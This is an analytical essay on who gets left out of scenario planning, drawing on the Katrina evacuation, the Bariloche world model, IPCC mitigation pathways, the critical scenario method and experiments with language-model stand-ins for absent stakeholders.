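Planners in New Orleans knew that many residents couldn't drive away from a hurricane. According to *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of a 2006 US Senate committee report, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) reported in a May 2002 summary that about 100,000 people had no transport. A 2001 work plan had already included a request for pick-up points for them.

The exercise barely covered how these people would get out before the storm. Louisiana's planners proposed 14 topics, but FEMA found the proposal too expensive, so the state cut six topics, including evacuation before landfall. Officials later explained that other studies and the state's own plans covered evacuation, while hardly anyone had planned for the aftermath. Given the small budget, that was a sensible choice if the existing plans worked.

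The participants came from federal and state agencies, 13 parishes (Louisiana's counties) and five volunteer agencies. Some powerful people were missing too, including FEMA's director, the governor and the mayor. *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006), the record of a Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee hearing, includes one exercise designer's view that these three could have reached binding agreements if they had taken part.

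The exercise's draft plan did mention people without cars. School and city buses would carry them, along with any available specialised vehicles. At a follow-up workshop in July 2005, participants decided that 600 buses and 1,200 drivers should be ready 50 hours before landfall, to move stranded people once the storm had passed. They also judged that transport planning was less than 10% done. The city's emergency director told them he had reserved buses but didn't have enough qualified drivers.

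A second chapter of the Senate report, *Pre-Storm Evacuations*, traces what became of the various offers and duties.

| Who could have helped | With what | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| City health director | Draft agreements with the railway company Amtrak, the transit authority and the school board | The city's homeland security director halted the talks in June 2005 because hurricane season had begun |
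| Transit authority | 372 buses and 650 drivers | About 100 drivers volunteered; the city's emergency director turned down its offers that weekend because he had no shelters to send people to |
| State transport department | Finding buses, its job since April 2005 | Its head signed the plan and then did nothing to prepare |
| Governor | A request for federal vehicles | She asked for evacuation money, but not for transport |
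| Churches | Lifts from members with cars | The scheme had no agreed meeting points or destinations |

The transit authority thought a bus could take 40 people and their luggage out of the city, so moving 100,000 people would take 2,500 trips. A hundred drivers would each have had to make 25 trips to safety, which was at least 45 miles away. With 600 buses and two drivers for each, every bus would have made about four trips. The workshop had therefore found roughly the right scale of effort a month before the storm, but no level of government then arranged the buses.

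For people with cars, the evacuation went well. Beriwal's statement to the hearing, *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006), compares the exercise with Katrina. Her company had assumed that 36% of the people in the region would leave in time and that 61,290 would die. Instead, 80–90% left, and by the time of her statement Louisiana had reported about 1,100 deaths, with more than 3,000 people still missing. Katrina also passed east of the city, so the lower death toll doesn't show that the projection was careless. But even if 90% of the region's 1.7 million residents left, 170,000 stayed behind, so the evacuation could have gone well overall and still failed nearly everyone without a car.

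The lack of buses did further harm after the flood. Rescuers followed an idea from the exercise and dropped people on the nearest dry ground, where other vehicles were supposed to collect them. Many waited there for days without food or water.

### Overlooked, or counted and not provided for?

The planners had counted people without cars for at least three years, so their failure differed from the four errors that omission can cause in a risk estimate. Planners can have a correct estimate without being obliged to act on it.

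Inviting residents to the planning might not have helped. They could have asked which bus would come, where it would stop and who would drive it. But the city's emergency director told state and federal officials in person about the shortage of drivers, and none of them recruited any. He hadn't formally asked for help, which gave them an excuse. Residents, who had no authority, might have done no better.

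The bus drivers are a better example of people planners overlooked. The evacuation depended on drivers staying in a city they had good reason to leave with their families. A federal official recalled that much research remained to be done on how many drivers would be available and who would be liable for them. Drivers could have told the planners what would persuade them to report for work, such as a seat on the bus for their children. This resembles the second of the four errors, because one group's reaction changed what happened to everyone else.

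The city's homeland security director gave another explanation: most of the 100,000 chose to stay. The committee was sceptical, partly because officials may have counted a ride to the Superdome, a stadium inside the city, as an evacuation. Still, some people surely did choose to stay, and not always for lack of a car. In Mississippi, some residents had already obeyed two false alarms within a year. Others had no money left for life on the road because it was the end of the month, a problem that anyone living from payday to payday could have pointed out. A count of households without cars would miss these people.

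By contrast, the evacuation plan for motorists improved. When Hurricane Ivan threatened in 2004, people leaving New Orleans sat in traffic for 12 to 15 hours. The governor ordered a better plan, and state agencies worked on it with engineers and parish leaders and held focus groups with residents. During the evacuation before Katrina, delays were no longer than two or three hours. The focus groups may have helped, but the state had also had a full trial run, and it didn't have to provide vehicles or drivers for motorists.

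Much of this doesn't transfer to AI. Louisiana had past hurricanes to learn from and could count its households, and an evacuation plan doesn't change a storm's path, whereas a company or a rival government might respond to a plan by changing what it does. But any plan, including one for AI, can rely on work that no organisation has agreed to do. If an AI scenario has displaced workers receiving a monthly payment, readers can check which office would process the claims and whether it could handle ten times the usual number, without having to predict how AI will develop.

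### A model that started from hunger

Donella Meadows and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote *The Limits to Growth* (1972) for the Club of Rome, a private group concerned with global problems. The book used a computer model to project population, food, industry, pollution and natural resources to the year 2100. It concluded that if existing trends continued, growth would reach its limits within a hundred years, probably followed by a sudden fall in population and industrial capacity. The model treated the world as one unit, so its averages combined hungry families in Bolivia with overfed ones in Boston.

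The Club of Rome helped arrange a discussion of the model's early results in Rio de Janeiro in 1970. Some of the Latin Americans there disagreed with the model's basic assumptions and asked the Bariloche Foundation, a research institute in Argentina, to build another. Amílcar Herrera, who led the work, explained it at a 1974 symposium (*Latin American World Model*, ed. Bruckmann, 1976). His first premise was that the catastrophes in such forecasts were already "an everyday reality for a great part of mankind". He said the rich countries were worrying about what might happen to them in 80 or 100 years, while people elsewhere were already starving.

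From that premise, Herrera's group set a goal, a world in which everyone has enough food, housing, health care and education, and calculated how to reach it, whereas the MIT model projected existing trends forward. They therefore included parts that the MIT model lacked, such as housing and education sectors. They also divided the world into regions and distributed labour and capital among the sectors to maximise life expectancy. In their model, population growth, which many people in rich countries saw as the root of the problem, was largely a result of living conditions.

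| | *The Limits to Growth* | Bariloche model |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Where do present trends lead? | How can everyone's basic needs be met? |
| Main obstacle | Physical limits | The distribution of power and wealth |
| Economic growth | Bring it to a halt worldwide | Slow it in rich countries, which should also send part of their surplus to poor ones |
| Population | Bring births down to the level of deaths | Improve living conditions, so that births fall |

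The MIT team also hoped for a world where everyone's basic needs were met, but its model used averages, so it couldn't show whose needs those were. Herrera's group accepted that environmental damage could become very serious, but thought no worldwide policy for protecting nature would work until everyone had an acceptable standard of living.

Herrera, Scolnik and colleagues (1976) published the full model as *Catastrophe or New Society?*, with projections to 2060 of the growth and transfers needed to meet its goals. In the main projection, Asia ran out of new farmland by about 2010 and could no longer feed its growing population. Asia has avoided this without adopting the foundation's programme. Starting from the needs of poor people led the modellers to different advice, but their projection for farming was still wrong.

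The case illustrates the third error, a missing option, well, because a model without regions can't be used to test a transfer from one region to another. The case is much weaker evidence about who should take part, because Herrera's group changed the question as well as the authors. A team in Massachusetts that had asked how to feed everyone might have given similar advice. The group also had firm political views, and its members were not themselves hungry. It assumed an egalitarian society in which people don't value consumption for its own sake, and many Latin American economists would have assumed something else. *Resignifying "the old" and reconfiguring "the new"*, an article on the model's place in Latin American sociology, complains that people have recognised the model only as the ideological counterpart of *The Limits to Growth*.

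Herrera would have rejected the idea that one model was ideological and the other neutral. He argued that anyone who projects the present structure of the world into the future is also taking a position. This is too broad as a general claim, since a forecaster can expect a war without wanting one. It is fairer when a study recommends policies without having considered changing that structure as an option.

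An AI scenario could likewise start from the condition that every household in a country can pay for its housing and medical care in 2035, and work backwards. The calculation would be less certain than the foundation's, because Herrera's group knew how many calories a person needs and roughly what a house costs, but nobody knows how much AI will add to output or who will own it. The exercise would mostly show which assumptions about ownership and taxes the condition depends on.

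### Unequal incomes on the way to a cooler planet

Similar criticisms have since come up in climate research, where there are hundreds of scenarios to examine. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses "mitigation pathways" to show how the world could limit warming. Most come from large models that calculate the cheapest way to stay within a temperature limit, given assumptions about future population and wealth.

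*Equity assessment of global mitigation pathways in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Kanitkar, Mythri and Jayaraman, 2024) examines 556 of these scenarios, all of which limit warming to 1.5 or 2 °C and divide the world into ten regions. In every one, today's inequalities in income, energy use and emissions continue in 2050. Developed countries still burn more fossil fuel per person than developing countries, and they remove less carbon dioxide from the air. *No Equity in the IPCC AR6 Global Modelled Scenarios*, a poster by Jayaraman and Kanitkar for the UN climate talks, calls equity "completely absent" from the scenarios.

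Modellers reasonably reply that a pathway showing where it is cheapest to cut emissions doesn't settle who should pay for the cuts. *Fairness considerations in global mitigation investments* describes the IPCC's pathways as agnostic on that question, and works out each region's fair share of the investment separately. If cuts were cheapest in Kenya, for example, Germany could still pay for a solar plant there. Other researchers accept more of the criticism, saying that the models will never capture every aspect of justice but could do considerably better.

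Sharing the cost solves only part of the problem, though. To take an invented example, suppose a pathway assumes that 1.5 billion people in poor countries will each use 20 gigajoules of energy a year in 2050, when a comfortable life would take 60. If a foreign fund buys their solar panels, they save money but still have only 20 gigajoules each. Raising that to 60 would add 60 billion gigajoules a year in total, roughly a tenth of all the energy the world uses today. Someone would have to produce that energy cleanly, or people elsewhere would have to use less.

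The assumption can therefore make the pathway wrong as well as unfair. The pathway is cheap partly because the modellers assumed that a billion and a half people would stay poor. If those people get richer than expected, the world will overshoot its target or have to cut emissions faster. Their governments might also refuse to follow the pathway.

Policymakers use the pathways to see what is possible, so they also need some in which poor countries catch up. They need these even if large inequalities will probably persist until 2050 and a forecast that assumed them away would be dishonest. Kanitkar and colleagues look for the causes of the unequal results in the design of the scenarios and in the modelling framework, and suggest that the IPCC could learn more from differences between models and from outliers than from medians and ranges. If most of the 556 scenarios take their incomes from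 the same few projections, treating their agreement as independent evidence is an example of the fourth error.

Third World Network (2023) points out that the IPCC also selected which scenarios to analyse, using 1,202 of the 2,425 that researchers submitted, and argues that the panel's criteria made the selection unrepresentative. Some selection is unavoidable, because scenarios may be incomplete or disagree with known emissions. And looser criteria wouldn't have added many scenarios of a more equal future if modellers had submitted few.

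None of this shows that a modelling team from India or Kenya would have written different scenarios with the same software. The critics work at Indian institutes and have technical training, so they could find the problem by going through the numbers. A farmer in Bihar at a workshop on "sustainable development" would have been unlikely to notice an income assumption in a database.

This matters for a common compromise, in which a wide group invents the stories and specialists do the modelling. *Involving stakeholders in scenario-building* (2023) recommends something like it after a Norwegian project on climate policy. Ten researchers and eight outsiders, from fields such as business, politics and public administration, wrote the stories in a two-day workshop. Employers took part, but unions, environmental groups and the general public didn't. The organisers chose this deliberately because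 they gave priority to analytical skill. Looking back, they thought unions and campaign groups could have supplied that skill as well as the public's perspective. They still prefer to leave the second phase, which turns the stories into numbers, mainly to people with modelling experience. But the inequalities that Kanitkar and colleagues found are in the numbers, so having a union economist read the table of assumptions might help more than a second day of workshops.

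AI forecasters have no database like the IPCC's. Most published AI scenarios don't report incomes by region, so nobody could repeat the Indian researchers' analysis on them. If a team published even rough assumptions about who gets richer, critics would at least have something to check.

### The limit that few had modelled

For years, governments and modellers mostly worked with a warming limit of 2 °C. The small island states thought this was too high, because rising seas could make some of them uninhabitable. At the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009, they campaigned for 1.5 °C, but there was little research to support or refute their position. As late as 2014, the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report noted that only a limited number of studies had explored how to bring warming back below 1.5 °C by 2100.

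The Paris Agreement of 2015 included 1.5 °C as a limit to aim for, and governments asked the IPCC for a special report on it. By the time *Global Warming of 1.5 °C* came out in 2018, the panel had 90 pathways for meeting that limit to assess. They showed that carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall to net zero around 2050, about twenty years sooner than for 2 °C. The report also found that warming of 2 °C would destroy nearly all of the world's coral reefs, compared with 70–90% at 1.5 °C.

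Any modeller could have tested a limit of 1.5 °C instead of 2 °C ten years earlier, but few people with access to a model had a reason to try it until the islanders gave them one. Other causes were growing evidence about the dangers of 2 °C, cheaper clean energy, and support for the lower limit from more than a hundred countries by the time of the Paris conference. The islands also had power that most missing groups lack. The UN climate talks work by consensus, so even a very small country can hold up an agreement, while data workers have no similar veto over an AI company.

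The evidence that the demand changed the research is also stronger than the evidence that it changed the climate. Only nine of the 90 pathways kept warming below 1.5 °C throughout the century. In the others, warming passed 1.5 °C and later fell back below it through the removal of carbon dioxide from the air. Countries have since cut their emissions far more slowly than these pathways require.

A similar request to AI researchers would get a less precise answer. Climate modellers know fairly well how emissions affect temperature, so they can recalculate the rest when somebody changes the limit. A scenario team would have to guess most of the causes and effects, but the request could still be worth making. *AI 2040* describes a route to a future that its American authors chose. A group of African governments could ask the same team for a route to a different future, such as one in which every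 country can inspect and run the AI systems its hospitals depend on. The team might reply that this would delay everything by five years or make the models easier to steal. Either reply would give the governments a drawback to argue about.

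## How can absent groups be brought into a scenario?

A team that has left a group out of its scenarios can start to fix this without inviting anybody, by listing everyone the scenarios would affect and working out what happens to each group. The critical scenario method makes this a routine. Cairns, Śliwa and Wright (2010), in *Problematizing international business futures through a 'critical scenario method'*, designed it for business students because they thought the standard textbooks looked at the world almost entirely from the firm's side.

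### Four questions and a table

The team first builds four scenarios using intuitive logics, then asks four questions from the social scientist Bent Flyvbjerg. Flyvbjerg had studied a town-planning project in Denmark and, according to Cairns and Wright, found that people with power often presented after-the-fact justifications as their original reasons.

1. "Where are we going?" Each scenario is one answer, and it is the same for everybody.
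2. "Is this development desirable?" Every affected group gets its own answer.
3. "What, if anything, should we do about it?" Here "we" means whichever group the team is considering.
4. "Who gains and who loses, and by which mechanisms of power?" The team answers this last, looking across all the groups.

The answers go into a table with the scenarios along the top and the groups down the side. Each cell records how the scenario affects the group and how the group would probably respond. Three rows at the bottom list the main winners, the losers and whoever holds the most power.

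The worked example is a textbook case about Vizio, an American company that sells flat-screen televisions. The textbook mentions five groups, and the only one that loses is the factory workers in high-cost countries who made the older kind of set. Cairns and colleagues extend the list to twelve, adding groups such as villagers in India and China who burn discarded televisions on open fires to recover the metal, risking exposure to the four to six pounds of lead in each old screen.

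The four scenarios combine a growing or stagnant Western economy with consumers who do or don't care about the environment. If consumers care, the villagers lose their work, because regulated plants take the old sets. If consumers are rich and don't care, the villagers do well, since there are plenty of sets to burn. Vizio probably does well in all four scenarios, because it has only 75 core employees and can easily change what it sells and where it buys parts.

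"Doing well" here means having plenty of work, which for the villagers also means handling the most lead. Cairns and colleagues want students to notice the health risk, but a single verdict per scenario hides the trade-off between work and health, and nobody asked the villagers how they would weigh the two. The published table is also a blank template, with question marks in place of the winners and losers. Filling it in for twelve groups would take 96 entries (12 groups × 4 scenarios × 2), and most would be guesses without further research.

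### Ships on a beach in Bangladesh

A table of winners and losers can't distinguish a group that loses a little from one that loses everything. In 2015 Cairns and colleagues, who by then included the decision analyst Paul Goodwin, added numbers. Their version has nine stages:

1. Write the scenarios.
2. List the stakeholders and what each one wants.
3. Score how far each scenario gives it to them.
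4. For stakeholders who fall well short, list the strategies they could try.
5. Score how well each strategy would work.
6. Rate each stakeholder's power to carry it out.
7. Predict which strategy each stakeholder will choose.
8. Work out what those choices do to everyone else.
9. Change the numbers to see which ones matter.

The example is the disposal of old ships in Bangladesh, where workers take them apart on beaches in dangerous and polluting conditions. It has three stakeholders, all fictional but based on published research. GlobeTrade is a shipping company that mainly wants profit but also wants less pollution. GreenWorld is a campaign group that wants to end dirty ship breaking. The workers want to stay safe, but earning an income for their families matters more to them.

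GlobeTrade's profit scale runs from a loss of $15 million a year, which scores 0, to a profit of $180 million, which scores 10. On its pollution scale, sending 1.5 million tons of shipping a year to dirty yards scores 0 and sending none scores 10. Profit has a weight of 0.6 and pollution 0.4. If the industry doesn't change, GlobeTrade scores 8 for profit and 0 for pollution, so its total is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 0 = 4.8.

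| Scenario | Effective global rules? | Bangladesh commits to cleaner practices? | GlobeTrade's score | GreenWorld's score | Workers' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Cooperation | Yes | Yes | 5.8 | 10.0 | 4.5 |
| World Divided | Yes, on paper | No | 3.6 | 6.6 | 1.8 |
| Bangladesh Goes Alone | No | Yes | 4.4 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Business as Usual | No | No | 4.8 | 0.0 | 9.1 |

The workers do best in the scenario where GreenWorld does worst. Most of their families live in rural areas with few jobs and no state support, so closing the yards would take away their livelihood. It is less clear why they score 4.5 in Global Cooperation, where most of their jobs disappear, but only 1.8 in World Divided, where some yards stay open. Foreign investment or better safety might explain it, but the paper doesn't report separate scores for the workers' income and safety.

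The power ratings are probabilities on a scale from 0 to 10. GlobeTrade has up to three strategies. In Business as Usual they compare like this:

| GlobeTrade's strategy | How well it meets GlobeTrade's aims | Power to carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Buy new ships and send old ones to clean yards | 4.0 | 4 |
| Buy new ships and sell old ones on the open market | 3.6 | 4 |
| Keep old ships as long as possible, then sell them on the open market | 6.0 | 7 |

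So the company keeps its old ships, and they probably end up on a beach. The workers' only strategy is to keep working, and their power to do that is rated 8 in this scenario and 0 in the two where Bangladesh cleans up. GreenWorld's power is rated 10 in every scenario because nobody can stop it campaigning, although its campaigning achieves nothing in Business as Usual. Judged by the power ratings alone, GreenWorld would seem the strongest of the three.

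Under Global Cooperation, GlobeTrade sends its ships to clean yards and GreenWorld gets everything it wants. Both organisations mean well, but together they cause most of the workers to lose their jobs. Cairns and colleagues conclude that somebody would have to invest in clean yards in Bangladesh, and in other kinds of work, because clean yards would probably employ fewer people. The government couldn't pay for this alone. A plan drawn up by GlobeTrade and GreenWorld might never have included this investment, since both were already satisfied.

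The last stage can also help a campaigner decide where to focus. Suppose GlobeTrade gives pollution a weight of w and profit a weight of 1 − w. In Business as Usual, the clean strategy scores 10 on pollution and 0 on profit, for a total of 10w. Keeping old ships scores the reverse, for a total of 10(1 − w). The clean strategy scores higher once w passes 0.5, not far above the company's 0.4. But GlobeTrade's power to carry it out would also have to rise from 4 to above 7, which is hard while competitors can use dirty yards and charge less. On these numbers, a campaigner should probably spend less time persuading the company to care about pollution and more time pushing for rules that bind its competitors.

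Each stakeholder's scale measures only how far that stakeholder gets what it wants, so a score of 9.1 for the workers and 4.8 for GlobeTrade doesn't mean the workers are better off than the company, and adding the scores wouldn't give a strategy's total loss. Cairns and colleagues chose all the scores themselves, from published sources, and call them "value-laden". They didn't interview any ship breakers. They do cite a newspaper report of thousands of people, including jobless workers, forming a human chain to save the industry, which is some evidence that workers put jobs first. People who had left the yards with injuries might have put something else first.

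### The same questions in a call centre

This invented scenario is told first from the AI supplier's side. In 2028 a supplier sells an AI system to a European airline, which has been sending its customers' calls to a centre with 6,000 workers in a poorer country. The system takes 10% of the calls after three months, 40% after six and 90% after a year. Customers wait less, the airline saves money, and two more airlines sign contracts with the supplier.

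That story answers Flyvbjerg's first question. The table answers the other three.

| | Is it desirable? | What could they do? | Who gains or loses, and by what power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (the client) | Yes, calls become cheaper | Speed up or slow down the handover | Gains, because it can end the contract |
| Workers | No, 5,400 of them lose their jobs | Leave early, refuse overtime, stop correcting the AI's mistakes | Lose, but have some power while the airline still needs them |
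| Their government | No, it loses tax and foreign income | Require severance pay, restrict the export of call recordings | Loses, because it can regulate the call centre but not the airline |
| AI supplier | Yes, it gains a customer | Cut its price now and raise it later | Gains, and has more power once the workers have gone |

The workers' row shows that the airline could run short of staff. After three months, people still have to answer 90% of the calls, which takes 5,400 workers. Suppose a quarter of the 6,000 leave as soon as they hear the news, hoping to find other jobs before everyone else starts looking. That leaves 4,500, which is 900 too few, so customers wait longer at the point when, in the supplier's story, they wait less. The airline could avoid this by paying a bonus to everyone who stays until their job ends, but it won't budget for one if workers appear in its scenario only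 as a falling cost.

The government's row changes when planning needs to start. If the supplier needs recordings of old calls to train its system, the government has the most leverage before those recordings leave the country. A minister who had read only the supplier's version might not start planning until the layoffs began, which would be months too late.

The table still leaves out the company that runs the call centre. It employs the workers, and it might buy an AI system itself and offer the airline a lower price. The method gives the team a reason to look for missing groups, but the team may still overlook some. The estimate that a quarter of the workers would leave is also an analyst's guess. The analyst might learn from one phone call to a worker that hardly anyone would leave, because people who resign lose their severance pay.

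### Does the method work?

In 2019 Cairns and Wright, who had helped invent the critical scenario method, wrote that there was "no empirical evidence of its efficacy in practice". They had taught the 2015 version to executives on a business course, who said informally that it took a long time but was easy to follow. For some of them it raised ethical questions about their own company's business model. This feedback is encouraging, but it doesn't show that anyone chose a better strategy. Wright and colleagues, also in 2019, warned that anecdotes about a method's success are not enough to show that it works in general.

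No test of the method seems to have appeared since. The same researchers ran a regional project in Tasmania, reported in *Branching scenarios seeking articulated action for regional regeneration* (Cairns et al., 2017), which is subtitled "a case study of limited success". The project combined scenarios with a Delphi survey, so it can't show whether the table of winners and losers helps. Cairns and Wright recall that the participants trusted the process and politicians backed it, but no person or organisation took charge afterwards and there was no single obvious next step.

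They also point out that a team can complete the analysis without the excluded people ever learning about it. If part of the complaint is that people deserve a say in their future, the table doesn't address that part.

### From consulting people to handing over the project

People who join a project can have more or less say in it. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four levels of participation, based on traditions from workplace design to political theory. The framework is about designing AI systems, but it fits scenarios well.

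| Level | What participants do | In the call-centre scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | Give preferences or information | Workers fill in a survey about whether they would leave early |
| Include | Discuss options that somebody else has drafted | Workers debate four finished scenarios |
| Collaborate | Help create the options | Workers and analysts write the scenarios together |
| Own | Decide the question, the process and the result | A union commissions the scenarios and chooses what they are about |

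Delgado and colleagues applied the framework to 80 research projects that described their approach as participatory, and found that most only consulted participants. Only eight involved participants in deciding what the system was for, and none let them decide against using AI. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80. Of the 68 that asked people for their preferences or values, 57 did so only once.

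These figures support the complaint that much participation is tokenism. But consulting people isn't always tokenism, and Delgado and colleagues don't say that every project should hand over ownership. If the airline wants to know how many workers would leave early, a survey is the right tool. The survey becomes tokenism when the airline has already made the plan's main decision but announces that workers helped shape the plan. One check is whether participants could have rejected the premise, for instance by writing a scenario in which the airline keeps its human staff.

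Practical constraints explain part of the pattern. Delgado and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners from these projects, who described tight budgets, pressure to publish and managers with other targets. One admitted that by "participatory" they often meant two hours of participation. Another team started with the people it could easily contact, and left out those it most wanted to benefit. A small scenario team would also be tempted to start with easy contacts. If it has only two hours, it may do better to talk to a few people it doesn't know than to a larger group of acquaintances.

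Farming communities in India, Indonesia and the Philippines have developed their own scenarios. Cairns and Wright report that some local action followed, though it was too early to tell whether it would last. Companies and ministries can still ignore such scenarios. The Mont Fleur project in South Africa reduced that problem by bringing opposing sides together before the end of white rule. In one of its scenarios, "Icarus", a new government spends too much and the currency falls. The organisers then distributed 20,000 copies of the report and held more than 100 workshops. Cairns and Wright doubt that the population benefited in the long run, and cite South Africa's later rankings for corruption and happiness. Those rankings depend on so much else that they are weak evidence for or against the project.

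A few participants can't speak for millions of people, so it helps to decide whether each one is there as a witness or a delegate. A call-centre worker can be a good witness to how colleagues reacted to the last round of layoffs even if nobody elected her, but she can't agree to a severance deal on their behalf. A delegate needs some way for the people she represents to instruct or replace her. A union may have one, but a workshop organiser can't create one just by calling a participant a delegate. Organisers who want witnesses should invite several who are likely to disagree, such as a new recruit and a supervisor.

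### Speaking for those who can't attend

Some affected people couldn't take part even if a project had unlimited money. A researcher working on social welfare told Delgado and colleagues that children were stakeholders in the project but had no say, because the law treats them as incapable of making such decisions. Wright and colleagues want scenario methods to take account of future generations, who are even harder to consult. When a team can't involve everyone, Cairns and colleagues recommend using "legitimate proxy groups" or having participants role-play those who are absent.

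It isn't obvious what makes a proxy legitimate. A children's charity can consult children, but people born in 2090 can't advise their proxy or dismiss her, so the team has to judge her by her arguments. She can't know what those people will enjoy, but she can reasonably assume that they will want to be able to reverse bad decisions. A proxy for animals has more evidence, since vets and biologists can recognise injury and stress. Nobody knows whether AI systems have interests. Their proxy could explain what would be bad for them if they did, and the team could report this separately from the losses it is sure about.

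Proxies also need different rules from other players. People who don't exist yet can't strike or sue, so letting their proxy do so would make a tabletop exercise less realistic. The proxy could instead make the other players write down, each turn, which of their actions nobody could later undo. In the critical scenario table, future people would have entries for how each scenario affects them but none for how they respond, so the team would have to find another row in which somebody acts for them. AI systems often have a player already, but someone trying to predict an AI's next move has little reason to ask whether the last move was bad for the AI, so a second person should consider that.

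Role-play has some support from experiments on predicting decisions in real conflicts. Cairns and Wright report that students who acted out the roles matched the real decisions about 90% of the time. But it may be harder to play a type of person when there is no opponent, and students at one citizens' assembly struggled to do this.

### Stand-ins played by language models

In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) describe an AI tool they built to do the job after seeing those students struggle. They tried the tool at a later three-day assembly, where 19 students discussed how their university could reach its climate goals. The participants were young and already keen on the subject, and included no university staff.

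In a one-hour session, four small groups spent 30 minutes drafting questions for a panel of experts while a tool transcribed their discussion. The language model GPT-4o then invented three people whose views were missing, often a local shop owner or a university maintenance worker. Each group read their life stories and chose one person. The model wrote what that person would disagree with and find missing, and could also suggest a question for the panel.

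The students liked the tool and agreed most strongly that it had started a discussion about missing perspectives, with an average rating of 6.16, apparently out of 7. The suggested questions got the lowest rating, 5.42. Most didn't reach the panel, although at least two groups adopted a question about the costs to small businesses. Some students found the questions too general, which may be partly because the model was instructed to keep them "relatively general".

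Students also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them, but Fulay and Roy acknowledge that the students had spent the day in other discussions as well and that there was no comparison group. Fulay and Roy didn't show the invented people to real people who resembled them. They note that language models tend to be less accurate about minority groups and can turn them into caricatures. One student worried that the tool could become a poor substitute for inviting a wider range of people.

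That worry seems justified here. One student said that maintenance staff know more than the university's president about where waste occurs. This is probably true, but GPT-4o had no information about which boiler was leaking. The students learned from the tool whom they should talk to, and such people already worked at the university. Newer models would probably write more convincing characters, but they would also lack that information unless somebody had written it down.

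Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, go much further and replace the whole workshop with a simulation. A single Gemini model plays five experts on Germany's energy transition, who argue and then agree on 15 factors and how strongly each one affects the others. A computer uses these judgments to generate 10,000 possible paths to 2050. The same model then plays ten stakeholders, including industry, consumers, unions and "environment and nature", who settle on a path that reaches net-zero emissions with little use of hydrogen. Finally, it plays three modelling experts, who turn that path into numbers.

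The panel's choice of net zero is weak evidence of what real stakeholders would want, because the panel had instructions to prefer paths that reach it by 2050. Ross and Ross also report no comparison with a human panel. They do keep the full transcripts, more than 250,000 words, so critics can look up why the panel made each choice, as they could for few human workshops.

The voting rule leaves the unions with less influence than their place on the panel suggests. All ten stakeholders share one set of scores for how well each path meets each criterion, and they differ only in how much weight they give the criteria. The final score for path p is the average over the R stakeholders:

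V(p) = (1/R) Σᵣ Σ꜀ w(r, c) × s(p, c)

Here w(r, c) is the weight stakeholder r gives to criterion c, and s(p, c) is the score everyone has agreed on. Suppose one criterion is jobs, the union cares about nothing else, and the other nine stakeholders give it no weight. The average weight on jobs is then 0.1. Scores run from 1 to 5, so the best and worst paths for jobs differ by only 0.4 points in the total. If the union thinks the others have misjudged what a path would do to its members, it has to persuade them to change the shared score. In the ship-breaking example, each group had its own scores, so the workers' 9.1 and GreenWorld's 0 both stayed visible.

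The simulated stakeholders aren't independent of each other either. All ten come from one model, so a fact missing from the model is missing from all of them, and their agreement adds little evidence. Ross and Ross told the simulated experts to challenge each other, and suggest that different models could simulate different people. Using different models might help, though models trained on similar text may still have the same gaps.

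The main attraction of Ross and Ross's system is its low cost. They say it can produce new scenarios in days instead of months, at almost no extra cost, and they think this would help poorer regions that can't afford expert workshops. A ministry with no budget for workshops could use it for a first draft. But poorer regions also need scenarios that draw on local knowledge, and a model can draw only on its training data and instructions. The ministry could use part of the savings to pay a few local people to read the row about themselves and correct it.
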